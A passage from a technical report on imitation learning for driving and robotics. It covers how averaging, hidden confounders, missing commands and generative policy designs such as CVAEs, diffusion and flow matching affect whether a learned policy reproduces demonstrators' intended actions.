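When q is close to 0, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and the policy learns to turn left with probability 0.6. Raising q makes the loss more resistant to noise, but it also removes more of the minority's intention. The probability of turning left that minimizes the loss rises to 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.79 at q = 0.7, and 1 at q = 1.

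This is an advantage if the minority is wrong. Yu and colleagues trained one agent to land a simulated spacecraft and then altered some of its recorded actions at random. At a noise rate of 40%, ordinary cloning scored -72 and their method scored 218. The recordings came from one demonstrator with one goal, so the altered actions were true errors.

The gain was much smaller in an experiment on driving commands. Yu and colleagues trained a network to correct faulty commands using one image and the car's speed. At a noise rate of 10%, it chose the right command 37.8% of the time, compared with 31.7% for a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Low accuracy is expected because the image does not show the route. Yu and colleagues did not report how well the cars drove.

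### What the demonstrator saw and the learner did not

Research on *causal imitation learning* allows for the opposite possibility, that the demonstrator was right and knew more than the learner. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning require the expert and the learner to have the same inputs. If they don't, something missing from the recording, called an *unobserved confounder*, may affect both the action and its result. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. A learner that doesn't know about holidays may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. The destination at the T-junction is also a confounder, since it affects both the steering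 and whether the turn was right.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use the example of a driver who listens for car horns to show how much damage this can do. F, B and S describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side. Each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A horn sounds when an odd number of them equal 1. The driver takes action 1 on hearing a horn and action 0 otherwise. This is always correct, so the driver's average score is 1.

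A self-driving car without a microphone can still score 1 if it has cameras facing in all three directions, because it can work out from F, B and S whether a horn would sound. Without the side camera, every possible policy scores 0.5, because S is equally likely to make the total odd or even whatever F and B are. The driver's actions in the recordings also seem random, since half are 0 and half are 1 at any given F and B. Their variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from S. A policy that reproduces these frequencies perfectly has learned everything it can from the recordings, but it still scores 0.5.

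*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) constructs a similar case from drone footage of a highway. Drivers respond to the tail lights of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show. Perfect copying again scores 0.5, while the drivers score 1.

### A test of when imitation is possible

Zhang and colleagues also give a test for whether a learner with fewer inputs can match the expert. An engineer draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects, and then erases the arrows that leave the action. The learner passes if some set z of the policy's inputs blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome, so that no association passes along those paths once the inputs in z are fixed. A policy that copies the frequencies P(action|z) then performs as well as the expert. If no such set exists,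 no policy can guarantee matching the expert's performance.

At the T-junction the path is

steering ← destination → arrival at the right place

Nothing in the camera image blocks that path, so the test fails. With the cup, the test succeeds if people choose the handle or the rim purely out of habit. Habit affects whether the cup leaves the table only through the grip, so there is no other path to block. The learner can then do as well as the people did without knowing their habits, provided it copies how often they chose each grip. A policy that outputs the average grip has no such guarantee.

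Kumor and colleagues extend the test to sequences of actions, where a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier one. Suppose a driver knows her exit in advance and picks a lane early. The learner doesn't know the exit and may pick the wrong lane, but a navigation instruction appears before the exit. If there is still time to change lanes, a policy that follows the instruction can reach the right exit. Extra inputs can make imitation worse. A policy that also uses its current lane as a clue may miss the exit, because the recorded driver chose her lane knowing the exit, while the learner only guessed.

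A failed test means that in at least one system that fits the diagram, such as the horn example, no policy would match the expert. Imitation can still come close in other systems that fit the same diagram. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random systems for each of several diagrams. For a diagram that failed the test, ordinary cloning from all available inputs differed from the expert's average outcome by only 0.19%. The test also needs a correct causal diagram, which the engineer has to supply.

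Imitation may also be possible in some situations and not in others. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, describe a learner that doesn't know the speed limit and so tends towards the drivers' average speed, which is too fast for winding roads and too slow for highways. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect how fast people drive, so the learner can copy them safely. Accounting for such exceptions makes the test much harder. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always solves it.

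### Disturbances that neither of them saw

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combine hidden knowledge and noise in one equation:

a_t = π(s_t, u_t) + e_t

Here π is the expert's policy, s_t is the recorded state, u_t is what only the expert saw, and e_t is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the learner saw. In the ticket-pricing example, the experts know about seasons and events, which belong to u_t. Current operating costs belong to e_t because they shift the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set a profit margin.

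Hand jitter averages out because it is unrelated to the policy's inputs. Operating costs persist, so they affect both last week's price and today's. A policy that takes past prices as input can therefore predict part of the disturbance to today's price, and it mistakenly copies that part as if the experts had intended it, even with more training data.

Shao and colleagues assume that a disturbance has no effect after k steps. The history up to k steps ago then contains no information about the current disturbance, though it may still contain clues about what the expert knew. They train a model to generate the last k steps from this older history, then fit the policy to the generated histories and actions. The older history serves as what economists call an *instrument*.

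Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots whose expert had to follow a changing target speed. This speed was missing from the data, so it acted as a hidden intention. They also added disturbances to the states and actions. Ordinary cloning failed to learn a useful policy, with or without the history. The new method came closest to the expert, but its performance dropped as k rose from 1 to 20, because older history holds fewer clues. Engineers generally cannot confirm the value of k from data. The method also assumes that disturbances add to the action, which Shao and colleagues warn is often untrue in healthcare.

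Even when its assumptions hold, the method learns the expert's average action given the history. If a driver drifted left before the T-junction, that average can be close to a left turn. If the history contains no clue to the destination, the average is -0.2 again, and the car still hits the wall even though the method has removed the jitter.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the graphical test to much longer tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The expert knows which way its body is facing, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass steers into walls.

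The test identifies the compass as an input to leave out. Tagor and colleagues apply it to a short window of recent steps, because a full history of a thousand steps would be unmanageable. They combine it with reinforcement learning so that the robot can recover from its own errors. Their methods reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the confounding almost always failed. Cloning alone, with the correct inputs, reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot, so removing the compass was not enough by itself. The body's direction stayed hidden throughout, so the strict condition for imitation was never met, but the robot's position and joint angles contained enough information to make up for it. Tagor and colleagues knew the correct diagram because they had designed the wind and the compass,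 but an engineer with recordings from a real robot would have to work it out.

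## Giving the policy the missing intention

The simplest remedy for a hidden intention is to record it. Each training pair (o, a) becomes a triple (o, c, a), where c is a *command* such as "turn left", and training adjusts the network to

minimise Σ ℓ(F(o_i, c_i), a_i)

Codevilla and colleagues write the command as c = c(h) because it depends on the driver's internal state h, but it need not reveal all of h. For example, a turn signal shows which way a driver is about to go but not why.

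At the T-junction, sixty recordings now include the command "left" and forty include "right". Under squared error, the policy still averages, but only over drivers who wanted to go the same way, so it learns a mean of -1 for "left" and +1 for "right". The remaining variance falls from 0.97 to 0.01, and what is left comes from the jitter of the drivers' hands.

### Two hours of driving and four commands

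Codevilla and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator with two towns. A person drove around Town 1 for two hours, pressing a button before each intersection to show what they were about to do. There were four commands: follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. For about 12 minutes of the drive, software pushed the car off course so the data included the driver's corrections.

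A driving network can receive the command in two ways. In the first design, the command is an extra input beside the image and the speed, but nothing forces the network to use it. The second design has a separate output branch for each command. All the branches share the part of the network that processes the image, and the command selects the branch that drives the car.

Each policy then had to drive between 50 pairs of points in each town within a time limit. The points in each pair were at least a kilometre apart, and a route planner supplied the commands. Town 2 was new to every policy. An infraction is a collision or a departure from the lane.

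| Policy's inputs | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 | Km per infraction, Town 1 | Km per infraction, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and speed | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Also a vector to the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Also a command, as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Also a command, selecting a branch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

The vector to the goal hardly helped, even though it was accurate at every step and described the destination more precisely than "turn left". It points in a straight line, through any buildings on the way. If the street on the left is a dead end, a driver whose goal is to the left may have to turn right first. A network that sees one image can't infer this without a map, and the car eventually left the road on a shortcut toward the goal. An intention is useful to a policy only if the policy can infer from it what to do next.

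In Town 1, the car without commands drove more than twice as far between infractions as the car with branches. Codevilla and colleagues call this difference misleading. The car without commands had no destination, so it could take the easiest way through every intersection, while the car with branches had to make the turn it was given. In Town 2, the car with branches drove farther between infractions.

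They also drove a one-fifth-scale truck around a residential area with 14 intersections. With branches, the truck missed no turns and finished in 2 minutes 19 seconds on average, compared with 11.1% of turns missed and 4 minutes 13 seconds when the command was an ordinary input.

Commands did not address covariate shift. When the training data lacked the driver's corrections, the branched model's success rate fell from 88% to 56% in Town 1 and from 64% to 22% in Town 2.

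### Is the variation random?

Codevilla and colleagues object to treating the variation as chance because such a policy misses the cause of the behaviour and leaves the passenger without control. They are clearly right about control. If a route has five junctions with two exits each, a car that picks exits at random follows it about 3% of the time. The experiment doesn't measure this, though, because the policy without commands was trained on squared error and returned a single action. Its failures come from averaging as well as from not knowing the route.

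A command gives the policy the driver's direction but not her reason for choosing it. She may have been going home or avoiding a traffic jam, so most of the cause is still missing. When either direction will do, a random choice is adequate, and a command only adds work for whoever has to give it.

### Where the labels come from

Pressing a button at every intersection is tedious, and most existing recordings have no such labels. An engineer can instead add commands after the drive, based on the driver's later actions, which the policy can't see. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* at Wayve, a self-driving company in London. Their drivers chose their own routes through a European city for about 30 hours, and the team then labelled the recordings "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right" to match the route taken. Wrong turns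 do no harm because they still show how to make the turn the driver took.

Hawke and colleagues tested their three main models on public streets, where the models completed 70–78% of left turns and 82–87% of right turns. The model with only a front camera often drove straight past narrow side roads when commanded to turn. They attribute this to the camera, which did not show enough of the side road. A policy that knows where to go may still lack other information that the driver had.

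Wrong labels make the policy average left and right turns again. Suppose one command in ten is wrong at the T-junction. The recordings labelled "right" then contain 36 right turns and 6 left turns, and their mean is +0.71 instead of +1. The remaining variance, averaged over the two labels, is about 0.36, compared with 0.01 when the labels are correct.

Separate branches also make poorer use of the data. In *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024) point out that each branch learns only from the recordings for its own command, so a car may turn right well but left badly. They let the branches use each other's features and also changed the steering output from regression to classification. The new model's success rate in unfamiliar surroundings was on average 62% higher than the original design's.

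### Inferring an intention that nobody recorded

Sometimes the recordings contain no obvious label, for instance when people differ in style. An engineer can then treat the intention as a latent variable and infer it. (Latent variables also help a policy to represent several actions, whether or not they correspond to anything a person intended.)

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, start from a method that, like that of Hudson and colleagues, trains the policy against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell its actions from a person's. Here the policy also drives in a simulator. InfoGAIL adds an input c, a code that the program draws at random before each drive and keeps fixed until the end. Since the policy could simply ignore the code, a third network, Q, tries to guess it from the driving τ, and training rewards the policy when Q guesses well. The quantity to maximise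 is

E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

H(c) is the entropy of the code, or how uncertain it is in advance. I(c; τ) is the *mutual information*, or how much the driving reveals about the code. The left side is zero if Q does no better than chance, and equals H(c) if Q is always right and certain. In practice, Q predicts the code from one observation and action at a time, because processing whole drives would take too much computation.

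One test used 80 human drives in a racing simulator, in which the driver passed another car on the left or the right. Without any labels, training matched one code to passing on the left and the other to passing on the right. Q assigned 81.9% of the human driver's actions to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for ordinary clustering and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. The original method, which had no code, produced a car that began passing on the right and then suddenly swerved left. Its discriminator scored single steps, so it could not detect that the two halves belonged to different plans.

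The engineer has to specify how many codes there are and how often each occurs, which is a problem if nobody knows the intentions. The test used two equally likely codes. At the T-junction, equally likely codes could not both match the data and separate the drivers cleanly. If one code always turned left, the other would have to turn left 20% of the time to bring the total to 60%.

People also change their minds during a task, which a fixed code can't capture. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) jointly learns a policy π(a|s, x), where s is the state and x the current intention, and a rule for how x changes from step to step. Training alternates between two stages. The first uses the current model to find the most likely sequence of intentions for each demonstration. The second updates the policy and the rule, treating those intentions as if they had been recorded.

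The IDIL paper tested this on a simulated agent that had to visit several landmarks in any order. With five landmarks, the expert scored 40.1, behaviour cloning scored -6.3 and IDIL scored 27.9. Given the true intentions for 20% of the demonstrations, IDIL scored 32.8. A few labels also show which inferred intention corresponds to which landmark, which IDIL can't determine from unlabelled demonstrations.

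The results from people were more mixed. When a person and a robot moved boxes together, the partly labelled version identified the person's intention 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Yet a method that ignored intentions did the task as well as the human experts, so knowing the intention made no difference to moving the boxes, although it helped to predict the person. Seo and Unhelkar also assume that the set of intentions is finite and known in advance.

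Inferring the intention behind a finished demonstration doesn't tell a policy what to do next time. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a randomly drawn InfoGAIL code need not match the style of the driver the simulation is meant to reproduce. The program first needs data on that driver's behavior. This may work for style, which lasts from one junction to the next, but a destination may not show in the driver's behavior before the turn. In that case, a passenger or a navigation system still has to choose the code.

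### When the policy ignores the command

Many recent robot policies take a written instruction instead of one of four commands. *Vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, start from a large network trained on images and text and learn to output actions. An instruction can describe far more than "left" or "right", but the policy may learn to act without using it.

*LangForce* (2026), *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) all explain this with the same bound. In this report's notation, it is

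I(a; c | o) ≤ H(c | o)

The left side measures how much information the command adds about the action once the policy has the image, and the right side measures how uncertain the command is given the image. At the T-junction, the right side is 0.67, and the command can lower the cross-entropy by that whole amount, to zero.

Suppose the data come from a hundred different T-junctions, each recorded once with one command. A network can recognise each junction by its trees and shop fronts, so it can predict the command from the image, and H(c|o) is close to zero. A policy that ignores the command then has almost the same training loss as one that uses it. *APT* argues that training tends to find the policy that ignores the command because it is simpler. Such a policy seems to work on the recorded commands, but it fails when someone gives it a different command at a familiar junction.

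*LA4VLA* (2026) demonstrates the effect by giving a robot policy an instruction to move one way and an image associated with the opposite movement. The robot's motion shifted towards the direction associated with the image.

The natural remedy is to pair the same scene with several commands. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, did this for NAVSIM, a collection of real driving scenes, each with only the command the driver followed. They added every other feasible command at 14,918 intersections. Nobody had driven these alternative routes, so for each one the team used a simulator to score 4,096 candidate paths on safety and how well they followed the command, then chose the best.

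Before this extra training, a leading model called Hydra-MDP followed 69.6% of commands. By comparison, a car that always took the recorded route would follow a little over 40%, because the test intersections had 2.3 feasible commands on average. The extra data raised Hydra-MDP's figure to 74.8%, and it raised the figure for TransFuser, a widely used imitation model, from 67.5% to 81.5%. Wu and colleagues' own model, which also trains directly on whether a path follows the command, rose from 73.9% to 87.6%. But while TransFuser followed more commands, its score for safe and efficient driving fell from 83.4 to 72.6. Wu and colleagues attribute such drops to turning being harder than driving straight.

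*SimLingo* (2025) applies the same idea to language. Its training data pair one view with several instructions and a suitable path for each. The model carried out 73.0% of test instructions, compared with 28.2% for a version trained only on the simulator's own instructions.

Most driving models still do badly when the command changes. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) tested 23 public models by giving them each scene with two different commands. In 334 cases, the car could reach the new route within two seconds. To succeed, a model had to respond correctly to both commands, change its path noticeably and drive safely on the road. The best model succeeded in 22.5% of cases, and the average was 10.0%. TransFuser scored 13.8%, far below its result in the other test, which checked only whether models followed the command and also included the original commands.

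The models that drove best on the original routes were among the worst at this. Every model with a driving score above 85 succeeded in at most 1.8% of the cases. As with the car without commands in Town 1, a policy can get a good driving score even if its actions don't depend on where it should go.

A model that fails to carry out a command has not necessarily ignored it. *Language2Drive* (2026) warns that a model may distinguish two commands and still be unable to carry one of them out. An engineer can check by comparing the model's outputs for two commands on the same image. If the outputs are identical, the command has no effect. If they differ and the car still fails, the problem is probably in planning or control.

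### What a command leaves open

A policy that follows every command can still lack part of the driver's intention. Suppose the road to the left of the T-junction has two lanes. Half of the drivers who turn left steer -1 into the inner lane, and half steer -0.8 into the outer one. A regression policy given the command "left" learns -0.9 and drives along the line between the lanes. The choice of lane adds a variance of only 0.01, the same as the jitter. Adding the command lowers the loss from 0.88 to about 0.02, so an engineer could easily conclude that the command has solved the problem.

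Language instructions leave similar gaps. "Pick up the cup" doesn't specify whether to grasp the handle or the rim. A longer instruction can settle this, but only if people recorded such details with the demonstrations and the policy learned to use them.

Many driving systems give the policy points along its route, which avoids the limits of commands like "left" and "right". Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that one point was not enough. Their demonstrator was a program that knew the whole route, while the policy received only the next point. When that point lay in a neighbouring lane, the car steered straight for it and ignored the traffic.

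They first removed a small module that added the point late in the computation, and instead fed the point in alongside the image features. This raised the driving score on long simulated routes, which combines distance completed with a penalty for infractions, from 34.1 to 40.7. They then supplied the previous, current and next points together. The score rose to 42.1, which is within the variation between training runs, but the gain was clearer on a second set of shorter routes, from 87.3 to 89.3. However, the car headed less aggressively for the points, so it strayed from its route more often. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that models given simple commands lose track of their target, and that its own model, given richer route information, does much better.

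A fixed set of commands also can't express some intentions. Hawke and colleagues had to test their car on streets in a rough grid, because three commands can't specify the fourth exit of a roundabout. Adding commands helps only if the recordings contain enough examples of each.

Commands can also be impossible to follow. In ordinary recordings, every command describes something the driver did, so a policy never learns what to do when a passenger says "turn right" halfway through a left turn. The car should finish the left turn. Li, Gao and colleagues tested models on 580 cases in which the car had already committed to its route, and the models handled 35.0% of them correctly on average.

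## Choosing a policy that can represent several actions

A *generative policy* can represent several actions when a command leaves a choice open, such as which lane to turn into. It learns a distribution over actions and samples from it, so the car can take the inner lane on one drive and the outer lane on the next. But the policy doesn't learn which lane a particular driver wanted.

Generative policies come in several families. Most current versions output whole action chunks, but a single steering value at the T-junction is enough to show how they work. As before, the steering values of sixty drivers center on -1 and those of the other forty on +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group.

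### Mixtures of bell curves

Bishop's *mixture density network* outputs several bell curves instead of one. For each curve i it gives a centre μ_i, a width σ_i and a weight α_i, and the weights add up to 1. The density of an action a is

p(a|o) = Σ α_i N(a; μ_i, σ_i²)

where N is the bell curve. Training minimises minus the logarithm of this density at the recorded actions. To act, the policy picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws an action from it.

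Each recorded action affects the curves in proportion to how well they explain it. Curve i gets the share

r_i = α_i N(a; μ_i, σ_i²) / Σ α_j N(a; μ_j, σ_j²)

and the gradient on its weight is α_i - r_i. Suppose one curve has settled at -1 and another at +1. A left turn then gives the left curve a share of almost exactly 1, and a right turn gives it almost 0. Its average gradient is 0.6(α - 1) + 0.4α, which is zero at α = 0.6. The policy therefore learns both turns and how often people made them. Its average loss is -0.21, compared with 1.40 for the best single bell curve. (The loss can be negative because a narrow curve has a density above 1.)

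Such a network can approximate any distribution if it has enough curves, but training may not find a good approximation. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to push a block to a target. A mixture density network succeeded every time when given the positions of the objects, but only 10% of the time when given images. A squared-error policy succeeded 87% of the time with the same images.

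### Clusters with corrections

The Behavior Transformer of Shafiullah and colleagues replaces the curves with k clusters of recorded actions and represents each action as a cluster number plus an offset from that cluster's centre. A network takes the latest observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each cluster. The squared error on the offsets counts only for the cluster that contains the recorded action, so right turns have no effect on the left-turn offset. To act, the policy samples a cluster according to the probabilities and adds its offset to its centre.

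The probabilities have their own loss, called the *focal loss*,

-(1 - p)^γ log p

where p is the probability of the recorded cluster. Compared with cross-entropy, it puts more weight on actions that the policy considers unlikely. This helps the policy to learn rare clusters, but it also distorts the frequencies. With γ = 2, the best probability for a left turn at the T-junction is 0.54 instead of 0.60.

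In a 2022 test, a simulated arm had to push two blocks into two squares in any order. The Behavior Transformer placed both blocks in 71% of trials. None of the six other methods ever placed both, and some kept switching between plans.

A successor called VQ-BeT learns the clusters with a neural network. An encoder compresses an action chunk into a list of numbers, and VQ-BeT approximates that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, and so on. VQ-BeT learns the codebooks first and the policy afterwards. Datres and colleagues tried a version that learned both at once, but it was unstable. That version also drew codebook entries with equal probability at deployment, which would turn the 60–40 split at the T-junction into an even one.

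*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy in which a classifier picks the most likely code from a small codebook and a second network generates the fine movement in one step. On 18 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the best alternatives. But because it always picks the most likely code, it would never turn right at the T-junction. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy has kept every mode.

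### Scores for candidate actions

Florence and colleagues take a different approach, in which the network receives an observation and a candidate action and returns a single number, the *energy*. A low energy means that the action suits the observation. The corresponding distribution is

p(a|o) = exp(-E(o, a)) / Z(o)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would require the energy of every possible action, so training uses a sample of counter-examples ã_j instead and minimises

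-log [ exp(-E(o, a)) / (exp(-E(o, a)) + Σ exp(-E(o, ã_j))) ]

This loss is the cross-entropy for picking the recorded action from a set that also contains the counter-examples. If there are 255 counter-examples and the network gives every action the same energy, the loss is log 256, or about 5.5. It falls as the network lowers the energy of recorded actions and raises the energy of the counter-examples.

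To act, the policy must search for an action with low energy. It can draw many candidates, keep the best ones and search again near them. It can also move a candidate toward lower energy in small steps with some added noise, which is called Langevin sampling. At the T-junction, a right turn should have an energy 0.41 higher than a left turn, because log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A policy that picks the lowest-energy action would therefore always turn left, while one that samples from the distribution would sometimes turn right.

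An energy function can change smoothly while its lowest point jumps, so the policy can switch from -1 to +1 between similar junctions without producing the values in between. Florence and colleagues tested such jumps in a task where a particle had to head for one goal and then another. Their policy succeeded 95% of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while squared-error regression did so only in up to 8. Each situation in this task had one correct action, so the gain came from sharper switching rather than from representing several actions.

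Later comparisons were less favourable to the energy policy. It placed at least one block in only 1% of trials in the two-block task, and its average success rate in Lei and colleagues' tests was 8%. Pearce and colleagues chose diffusion models partly because sampling from an energy function is difficult.

### A latent code for the choice

A *conditional variational autoencoder*, or CVAE, represents the choice of action with a latent variable z. During training, an encoder takes the observation and the recorded action and outputs a distribution q(z|a, o). A decoder learns to reproduce the action from the observation and a z sampled from this distribution. At the T-junction, z could encode which way the driver turned.

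At deployment there is no recorded action to encode. The policy therefore draws z from a *prior* p(z|o), often a standard bell curve, and passes it to the decoder. This works only if the encoder's codes resemble draws from the prior, so training minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z|a, o) ‖ p(z|o))

The weight β determines how strongly training pulls the codes towards the prior. If β is too large, the codes for left and right turns become identical, so the decoder can no longer distinguish the two turns.

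### Turning noise into actions

Diffusion policies learn to remove noise from actions. In the version that Pearce and colleagues use, training picks a noise level j, draws random noise ε and blends it with the recorded action:

a_j = √ᾱ_j a + √(1 - ᾱ_j) ε

Here ᾱ_j falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the observation, the noisy action and the noise level, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at ε. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and repeatedly applies

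a_(j-1) = (1/√α_j) [a_j - ((1 - α_j)/√(1 - ᾱ_j)) ε̂] + σ_j z

where ε̂ is the network's guess, α_j = ᾱ_j/ᾱ_(j-1), and z is fresh noise of size σ_j. Each step removes part of the estimated noise.

Squared error still produces an average, but only over the actions that could have led to the noisy value. A guess at the noise implies a guess at the original action. The table gives the best guess at that action at the T-junction for noisy values of -0.5 and +0.5, ignoring the jitter.

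| ᾱ | Best guess from -0.5 | Best guess from +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (mostly noise) | -0.25 | -0.15 |
| 0.5 | -0.72 | +0.47 |
| 0.9 (mostly action) | -1.00 | +1.00 |

When there is a lot of noise, both guesses are close to the overall mean of -0.2. As the noise decreases, it becomes easier to tell which turn the noisy value came from, so the guesses move apart.

*Flow matching* uses straight lines instead. Training draws noise u, marks a point on the line from u to the recorded action,

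a_t = (1 - t)u + ta

and trains the network to predict the velocity a - u from that point, the time t and the observation. To act, the policy starts from a noise draw at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocities until t = 1.

Some of these lines cross. For example, a line from noise +1 to a left turn meets a line from noise -1 to a right turn at zero, halfway along. The velocities there are -2 and +2, and the network learns their weighted average, -0.4. The flow can still produce the correct distribution. With one steering value, a perfectly trained flow sends noise below about 0.25 to the left and the rest to the right, which gives the correct 60–40 split. But the averaging causes trouble for an engineer who wants to choose the turn by choosing the starting noise. *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation* (2026) describes how a chosen start can lose its identity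 at such crossings and proposes a way to preserve it.

These policies are slower than regression because they run the network repeatedly. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 5 to 100 evaluations per action for diffusion policies and presents flow matching as a way to reduce that number. Pearce and colleagues reduced the computation by encoding each image once and repeating only the smaller denoising network, which let their policy produce eight actions a second on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

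A user can discard an image generator's bad pictures, but a robot has to act on the sample it draws. Pearce and colleagues therefore also tried drawing many actions and choosing the one in the densest region. In their claw-machine example, this removed invalid actions and still selected actions for both toys. At the T-junction, however, this method would nearly always choose the left turn, because the samples would be denser there.

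They also found that guidance, which helped the binned policy of Yi and colleagues, can make a policy worse. Guidance favours actions that are typical of the current observation and rare elsewhere. Suppose left turns make up 10% of all recorded driving and right turns 2%. With a guidance weight of 1, the share of right turns at the T-junction would rise from 40% to about 69%, because 0.4²/0.02 is larger than 0.6²/0.10.

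### Sixteen routes on a map

Datres and colleagues compared these families on four simulated navigation tasks with known numbers of routes. The first had two routes around obstacles. The second had two left-or-right decisions in a row, which made four routes. The third had sixteen corridors to one endpoint, and the fourth had sixteen goals in a circle around the start. Each task came with 1,000 demonstrations. The policy saw one image at the start and had to output all 60 steps at once, so it could not correct itself along the way. A trial succeeded if the path avoided every obstacle, ended near a valid endpoint and was not suspiciously short.

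| Policy | 2 routes | 4 routes | 16 corridors | 16 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CVAE | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Learned codebook | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Flow matching | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Regression averaged the routes and never succeeded. The seven generative policies in the comparison did much better, but on the two tasks with sixteen routes their average success rates were only 37% to 52%, even though they covered 94% to 100% of the routes. A route counts as covered after one successful trial, so a policy can cover nearly every route and still fail in half its trials.

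The tasks are harder than most robot tasks, where a policy can get a new observation after a few steps. They also contain far more conflicting human actions than common robot benchmarks do, by the paper's estimate.

### How much a latent code has to carry

A policy can also fail in the opposite way, called *mode collapse*, by never using some of the modes it could represent. Datres and colleagues explain mode collapse in CVAEs by measuring how much information the code z carries about the recorded action. They measure it in nats, the unit of information when using natural logarithms.

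The code is the decoder's only source of information about which mode the person chose. If there are K equally likely modes and the decoder always reproduces the right one, the code has to carry at least log K nats. That is 0.69 for two modes and 2.77 for sixteen. For a single observation, the general bound is

I(a; z | o) ≥ H(M|o) - [H_b(ρ) + ρ log(K - 1)]

where M is the mode of the recorded action, H(M|o) is its entropy, and ρ is how often the decoder misses that mode when it receives the encoder's code. H_b(ρ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ. At the T-junction, the code needs 0.67 nats to identify every turn and about 0.35 if the decoder may be wrong 10% of the time.

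The bound requires a finite number of clearly separated modes and a decoder that returns one fixed action for each code and observation. The error rate ρ must also be at most 1 - 1/K, the error rate of picking one of the K modes at random.

Training, however, penalises this information. Let C be the loss of a policy whose codes match the prior exactly and so reveal nothing about the action. Its KL penalty is zero, which means that C doesn't depend on β. A fully trained policy must have a total loss of at most C, because otherwise ignoring the code would have been better. Since the reconstruction error can't be negative, the penalty β × KL is also at most C. The information in the code never exceeds the average KL, so

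I(a; z | o) ≤ C/β

This holds if training reaches a loss of C or lower and the penalty applies to each recorded action separately.

Suppose we measure reconstruction error at the T-junction as absolute error. Without a code, the decoder does best by always turning left, so C is 0.8. With β = 10, the code can carry at most 0.08 nats, far less than the 0.35 it needs. Datres and colleagues note that 10 is the default β in ACT, a well-known robot policy built on a CVAE, and conclude that this setting probably leaves one mode.

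That conclusion depends on the scale of the actions. If the engineer measured steering in hundredths, C would be 80, and β = 10 would allow 8 nats. But actions are usually scaled to a range near 1, and the default is then likely to cause collapse.

In the navigation tests, collapse began at values of β well below the theoretical limit. In the task with two routes, an error rate of 10% or less is impossible when β is above 1.25, but the success rate had already fallen from 90% at β = 0.1 to 17% at 0.31 and zero at 0.62. In the task with four routes, the limit was 0.365, and the success rate fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to zero at 0.04. The largest β tested was about 5, so the conclusion about β = 10 is an extrapolation, though a safe one for tasks like these.

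Datres and colleagues suggest a practical way to choose β. The engineer trains one policy with a small β, checks that it preserves the modes and notes its reconstruction error R and its average KL, D. At

β = (C - R)/D

this policy's loss would equal that of a policy that ignores the code. They recommend half that value, which was 0.125 for two routes and 0.014 for four. An engineer can also watch the KL during training. If it settles below the information the code needs, β is too large.

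Lowering β too far also reduces success. With two routes, it dropped to 77% at β = 0.001, probably because the codes had drifted away from the prior. One alternative compares the prior with all the codes in a batch as a whole, so left and right turns can occupy different regions without a penalty and the C/β limit no longer applies. But in the variant with the largest gap between encoder and prior, codes from the encoder led to valid paths 72% of the time and codes from the prior 57%, compared with 65% and 61% for an ordinary CVAE. Since a deployed policy can draw codes only from the prior, the variant gained nothing in practice.

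### Smooth maps and the actions in between

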